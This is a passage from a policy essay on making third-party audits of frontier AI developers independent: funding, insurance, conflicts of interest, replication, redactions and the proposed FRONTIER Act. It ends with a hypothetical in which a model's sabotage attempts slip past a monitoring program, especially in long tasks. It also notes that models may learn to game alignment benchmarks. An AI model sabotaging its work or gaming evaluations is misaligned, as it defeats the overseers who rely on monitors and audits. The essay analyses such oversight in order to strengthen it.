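Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, to bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. That could get the fund started quickly, but developers share an interest in mild findings, and if contributions were voluntary, they might soon cut them over findings they all disliked. A compulsory levy, like the fee that pays for the PCAOB's inspections of auditors, would prevent such cuts. The fund's reviewers would also need a right of access, or they would still depend on the developer's goodwill.

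Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators and business customers in high-stakes sectors. They don't recommend any of these funding models because there is little evidence on how well they work.

Insurers are attractive clients for audits because an insurer that covers a developer's accidents loses money if the auditor wrongly clears a dangerous model. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance for this reason. Another post from the institute, by someone who works for an AI underwriting company, adds that insurers gain from making customers safer after selling them a policy. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and monitor how people drive.

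Combining inspection with insurance has an old precedent. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, as Koivula and Tlaie recount. It became the first TÜV, a type of inspection body that now tests products ranging from cars to medical devices. But insurers could estimate the odds of a boiler failure because boilers were similar and failed often enough, while nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

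Some insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security.

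The proposal to have insurers commission audits is also partly circular, because insurers may need good audits before they can be relied on to commission them. A commentator in the Insurance Business article *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* expects mandatory audits to give insurers the information they need to write clearer policies.

Even a willing insurer would cover only part of the damage. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and the policy pays at most $1 billion. An audit that cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% would save the insurer $5 million a year on average and everyone else $495 million. The insurer would have no financial reason to spend more than $5 million a year on the audit.

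Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a way to make developers bear more of the loss. If the law made each firm pay part of the cost of its rivals' catastrophes, firms might form a mutual insurer, as many large US law firms have, and monitor one another. They would have the expertise that ordinary insurers lack, but they would have to reveal their secrets to competitors, and none would want to set a standard it might fail.

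Licensing private verifiers is closer to becoming law. Connecticut enacted a pilot this spring under which the state may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help developers defend themselves in court. A California bill that offered developers stronger legal protection failed. The Institute for Law and AI objects that under these schemes the developer would typically still select and pay the verifier. A developer needs to find only one lenient verifier among those licensed, and the legal benefit gives it more reason to look.

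A licensing body could remove most of this advantage by assigning verifiers itself, or by requiring developers to get its approval before changing verifiers. The FRONTIER Act does neither, but it lets the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, and the wording seems to allow a verifier that the developer did not hire. If the department used that power unpredictably, it could work like Gujarat's back-checks.

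The bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they commit wilful misconduct. Few organisations would accept the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But with this protection, a careless verifier would risk little beyond its licence, whereas an insurer would have to pay for the damage.

Governments could also do the most sensitive reviews themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared auditing in nine industries and found that public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe, information was sensitive and claims were expensive to check. It recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety tests that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight could audit governance and security. The cases show how governments have divided the work but do not measure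 which arrangement catches more faults.

### Cutting financial and personal ties

The bans on shares and side business need only honest declarations to work, but audits of AI developers also need a rule for shares that people can't yet sell. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. Until then, they should not review that company or its main rivals, since a shareholder in one developer can gain from a harsh report on another.

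Outsiders would struggle to check these declarations. The FRONTIER Act would make large private developers tell the government who owns 5% or more of them. At a company worth $500 billion, 5% is $25 billion, so hardly any reviewer would own enough to be listed.

A ban on side business would disqualify Accenture from reviewing Anthropic. The drawback is that a large consultancy can probably add staff faster than a nonprofit. But Accenture could still review a developer whose models it doesn't sell services around.

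A long cooling-off period for everyone might deter recruits who could earn more at a developer. It would be enough to bar the people who lead a review from joining the developer under review for a year, and to take anyone else off the work as soon as they start discussing a job there. METR could have applied the second rule to the evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic.

Rotation needs more adjustment. Evidence from financial auditing favours changing the lead partner over changing the whole firm, which suits AI audits because there are so few reviewers. But a five-year limit would be far too long. METR reviewed Anthropic's claims several times in 2026 alone, so limiting the number of consecutive reviews one person can lead would make more sense than setting a limit in years.

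These rules do not reduce access dependence. A reviewer with plenty of other work is less vulnerable to it. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck says that his organisation, Redwood Research, is "mostly not in the bind" because it doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers. Losing those relationships would be unwelcome but would not threaten Redwood's existence.

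### Widening the scope

A law could require every audit to cover certain risks, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for large platforms. The EU is also closest to settling what access an examiner of AI models should get. Draft rules on the European Commission's access powers cover model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the systems that run the model, and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, welcomed these rules.

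An American minimum would need new legislation and would have to cover subjects with little precedent. For example, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit third-party assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

Reviewers can get much of the benefit sooner by reserving part of their time for questions the developer hasn't approved. In the earlier example with ten areas, the developer cut the chance of finding a fault to 30% by keeping the reviewer out of the two risky ones. Suppose the developer instead picks five of the eight safer areas and the reviewer picks the sixth. If the reviewer recognises a risky area and chooses it, the chance rises to (5 × 6.25% + 25%) × 0.8 = 45%, close to the 48% from choosing all six areas at random. If the reviewer can't tell which of the five remaining areas are risky and picks one at random, the chance rises only to 36%.

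Reviewers can already report limitations, as METR and Apollo Research do. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), proposes that evaluators disclose enough for readers to judge an evaluation's limits and, where feasible, for other evaluators to repeat it.

Developers currently lose little when a limitation is reported. Buck describes the dilemma this creates for anyone who rates developers. If raters use their best guess about what a developer withholds, developers with unusually bad secrets gain by withholding them. If raters assume the worst, the developer's staff may know that the rating is wrong and stop taking it seriously. This happened when AI Lab Watch, a project that scored developers, marked Google down on security because Google had disclosed little.

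Financial auditors can decline to give an opinion. An AI reviewer could do the same instead of guessing or assuming the worst. This would put pressure on the developer only if someone treated the lack of an opinion as a failure. For instance, a government could refuse to buy a model without a full opinion, which would require no new auditing method.

### Testing and repeating the work

Researchers could validate AI audits much as they validate fingerprint comparison, by using test cases with known answers. They would train models with hidden faults and ask review teams to find them. Even a team that found all 20 planted faults could have a true miss rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

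Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. A low error rate would therefore be reassuring only about faults like those researchers planted.

Blinding can protect part of a review from sponsor bias. METR already keeps the developer's name from staff who are not directly involved. It could give them anonymous transcripts, mixed with transcripts from rival models, and ask them to decide which successes count. That decision mattered a great deal in METR's test of GPT-5.4. Reviewers may still recognise some models from their style, and blinding is impossible for auditors who work in the developer's office. Those auditors could gather the evidence and leave the scoring to colleagues.

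Buck thinks generating facts and analysing evidence require such different skills that one organisation may not need to do both. Separating them could also help independence, because the analysts would have less contact with the developer's staff. They would still need to see the private evidence.

The value of having a second team repeat a capability test depends on the two teams making different mistakes. Suppose each team misses 20% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both teams miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of faults. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%.

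Shared software is one cause of such correlation. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues that an AI auditor built on the same model as the system it audits will probably have some of the same blind spots. Human reviewers face this risk too when they rely on a model, as the Hugging Face investigators did when they used an OpenAI model for most of their reading. A second team should use a different company's model.

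Repeat checks are much harder to interpret when the question calls for judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often AI safety researchers agree on which of two research proposals is better. Researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The study compared each researcher's preferences with those of researchers in other pairs.

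Estimated agreement was 53% before discussion, compared with about 50% from guessing. After discussion, it was 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, and they estimate agreement on those pairs at 77%. A more common measure gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs.

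The study tested opinions about research proposals. Audit teams might agree more often, because they can examine records and test results, or less often, because the 77% comes from cases that Baig and colleagues selected for clear differences. Still, the result is a reason not to treat disagreement as evidence of misconduct.

In the earlier back-check example, 20% of auditors were dishonest. If honest reviewers contradict each other 23% of the time, in line with the 77% agreement, a contradicted reviewer has a 35% chance of being dishonest. If they contradict each other 47% of the time, in line with the 53% agreement, the chance is 21%, so the check adds almost no information beyond the original 20%.

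The second team can still improve the review. Each team could record its own view, discuss the differences and publish both the original and revised conclusions. Some researchers in the TASTE study disagreed only because one of them had misread a proposal, and discussion can correct such mistakes.

### Controlling what gets published

Giving up a veto right requires only a contract term, and Anthropic has already done it for METR. Reviewers can also describe redactions, but a description doesn't help much if the developer can remove nearly everything. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official examine a licensed verifier's full report and decide within 30 days whether a redaction was too broad. Until such a law exists, the developer and reviewer could name an outside referee, bound by the same confidentiality terms, to settle disputes over redactions.

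The bill permits redactions that protect a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". Attackers could misuse details of how a safeguard works. But the verifier assesses these same safeguards, so a developer could use this clause to remove the most important criticisms. The official should ask for a version that states how well a safeguard performed without explaining how to defeat it.

A public register of audit contracts would deal with opinion shopping. Each entry would appear when the parties sign a contract and would later show whether the reviewer published, withdrew or lost the job. Readers could then see whether a published pass was the developer's first attempt or its third.

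Developers may object that an entry could reveal an unreleased model. The register could keep the entry sealed until the model's release, or for six months if the developer never releases it. A developer might also call an early review "informal advice" to keep it off the register. Reviewers could prevent this by refusing to examine a model without an entry, but a developer would need only one willing reviewer to get around the rule.

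### The shortage of reviewers

The field now has a few hundred specialists, which may not be enough. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or US may need hundreds of public employees for AI auditing. Strict independence rules would reduce the number of specialists who qualify.

The shortage is a good argument against random assignment and frequent rotation, but a poor one against the publication safeguards, which need hardly any extra staff. It may also be less severe than it sounds, because there are few frontier developers. METR's November study of Anthropic took roughly half a person-year, the equivalent of two and a half people working for about 11 weeks. At that rate, ten studies a year at each of six developers would take about 32 person-years, and still under 100 if preparation and writing tripled the work.

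That calculation assumes that people can do one another's jobs, but a biologist can't replace an expert on deception. Brundage and colleagues suggest that reviewers subcontract work or form consortia to cover more subjects. Interface, a think tank, wants the EU's AI Office to accredit assessors. It also wants public grants and competitions to increase the number of assessors.

### Cooperation, secrecy and public money

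Developers that now invite reviewers voluntarily could stop if the terms became too demanding. METR has softened its demands partly to avoid this. The risk is probably greatest at companies with little history of outside testing. Brundage and colleagues found that Meta, Mistral and xAI engaged with outside assessors less consistently than OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the most experience of outside review, say they would accept a legal requirement to undergo it. Anthropic has said that frontier developers should have to submit dangerous models to independent evaluation. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act in September, the first time it had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment.

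These statements are only moderate evidence that developers would keep cooperating. The bill that OpenAI partly supports would let developers choose and pay their reviewers. It would also stop states from imposing their own audit rules for catastrophic risks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which names Illinois's law among the bill's targets. A developer could support all of this and still resist an assigned auditor. But if the law required an audit, a developer could not escape it by refusing to cooperate. It might still cooperate grudgingly, so auditors would need a legal right to documents and interviews.

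The need for secrecy can justify limiting who sees the evidence, but it doesn't require letting the developer choose the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the developer's premises, or letting software analyse material that is too sensitive to share. The software should not run on the developer's own model, for the same reason that a second team should avoid using that model. The FRONTIER Act would also exempt assessment reports from the federal law that lets the public request government documents.

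Each additional person who sees confidential material makes a leak more likely, which limits how many teams can repeat an audit. Having a second team repeat it with full access would still be a large improvement over having no team repeat it.

A government that pays for audits has its own interests. It may want its country's developers to beat foreign rivals, or may rely on their models for defence. The cuts to the PCAOB's budget show that funding an auditor through a levy doesn't protect it from politicians who control how much it can spend. Stein and colleagues consider public bodies potentially the most independent type of auditor, but also inflexible.

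A government's bias will often differ from a developer's, so if a government institute and a privately funded team both find a model dangerous, neither funder's interests easily explain the result. This safeguard fails when the government and the developer both want a quick release, so audits by institutes from more than one country would be useful. The UK AI Security Institute already tests American models, though it has no power to demand access to them.

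### Cotra's objection that there is no standard to audit against

Cotra's September 2026 objection to relying on evaluators' conclusions applies to auditing itself. If companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to test, and there is no settled way to test them, an audit of those claims would mostly report the auditor's opinion. Even a good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that the model learned in training to game the benchmark.

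Others describe similar gaps. The Center for Democracy and Technology sees little agreement on what the key risks are. The UK AI Security Institute lists open questions from a discussion among evaluators, including which measures to prioritise and what information to share. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) criticises the fact that the companies building the models also decide what counts as passing.

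The FRONTIER Act would not stop developers from choosing lenient verifiers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, licensed verifiers would check that risk mitigation is good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model promises $50 billion in benefits, and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. A verifier who puts the chance of disaster at 1% expects $10 billion in harm and passes the model, while one who puts it at 10% expects $100 billion and fails it. Both may be honest, and no accepted method can show which is right, so the developer can hire the one who would pass the model.

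Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence about risk and publish as much of it as possible. This would let companies copy safety methods that work, since they mostly learn about one another's methods from public documents. It would also let scientists who gain less from fast progress help set the standards. It would expose weak or "overly-friendly" evaluators, because readers could check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Cotra accepts that this has limits. The Hugging Face investigators, who included Cotra, published their methods but not their prompts or code.

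The argument is strong against a certificate that declares a developer safe, but much weaker against narrower audits. These can cover questions that have right answers even if the science of AI control has none. An auditor can already check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether the tested version is the one on sale, and whether the public report matches the internal one.

Independence is no less important when there is no standard. The more a conclusion depends on judgment, the more room there is for the allegiance effect. Publishing the evidence helps because other experts can reach their own conclusions, but METR's November assessment showed how much of the best evidence a developer may redact. When that happens, readers have to rely on the auditor's judgment, so it matters a great deal who chose the auditor.

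### One invented review under two sets of terms

A hypothetical developer called Halden is about to release a model that can write software for days without supervision. Halden relies on a monitoring program to catch the model if it sabotages its work. The program catches 90% of sabotage attempts in tasks that take under an hour, but only 60% in longer ones. In June, it missed a real attempt.

Halden hires a reviewer, receives a critical draft, ends the contract and tells nobody. It then hires Larkfield, a small firm that will get a third of its annual income from the job. They agree that Larkfield will spend ten days testing the April version of the model on tasks of under an hour. Larkfield will also read 300 transcripts that Halden has selected from March to May. Halden can redact or veto the report, and one member of Larkfield's team has applied for a job at Halden. Larkfield publishes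 this summary:

> Halden's monitoring caught 90% of our sabotage attempts. We found no sabotage in the 300 transcripts we read. In our view, the monitoring is adequate.

Both factual statements are true. But if the model attempted sabotage ten times, five of them in long tasks, the monitoring would miss 2.5 attempts on average, while a reader would expect it to miss one.

Now suppose Halden and Larkfield adopt the safeguards that are ready now. The job applicant leaves the team. Larkfield keeps two of its ten days for its own questions and uses them to test longer tasks. A second team repeats a fifth of the tests, Halden gives up its veto, and a public register shows that an earlier reviewer left without publishing. Larkfield's summary is now much more useful:

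> Halden's monitoring caught 90% of our sabotage attempts in tasks under an hour and 60% in longer tasks. A second team repeated a fifth of our tests, with similar results. Halden selected the transcripts we read. We saw none from after May and did not test the version now on sale, so we give no opinion on whether the monitoring is adequate. Halden removed two passages about how the monitoring works.

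Readers still don't know about the June incident, but they can see that nobody outside Halden checked for incidents. They also know that an earlier reviewer left, but not why.

Halden still chose Larkfield and supplies a third of its income. Larkfield designed the sabotage attempts, and a team that hoped for another contract might have made them a little too easy to catch. Against more determined attackers, the monitoring might have caught only 40% of attempts in long tasks. The second team would not have noticed that the attempts were too easy, because it repeated Larkfield's.
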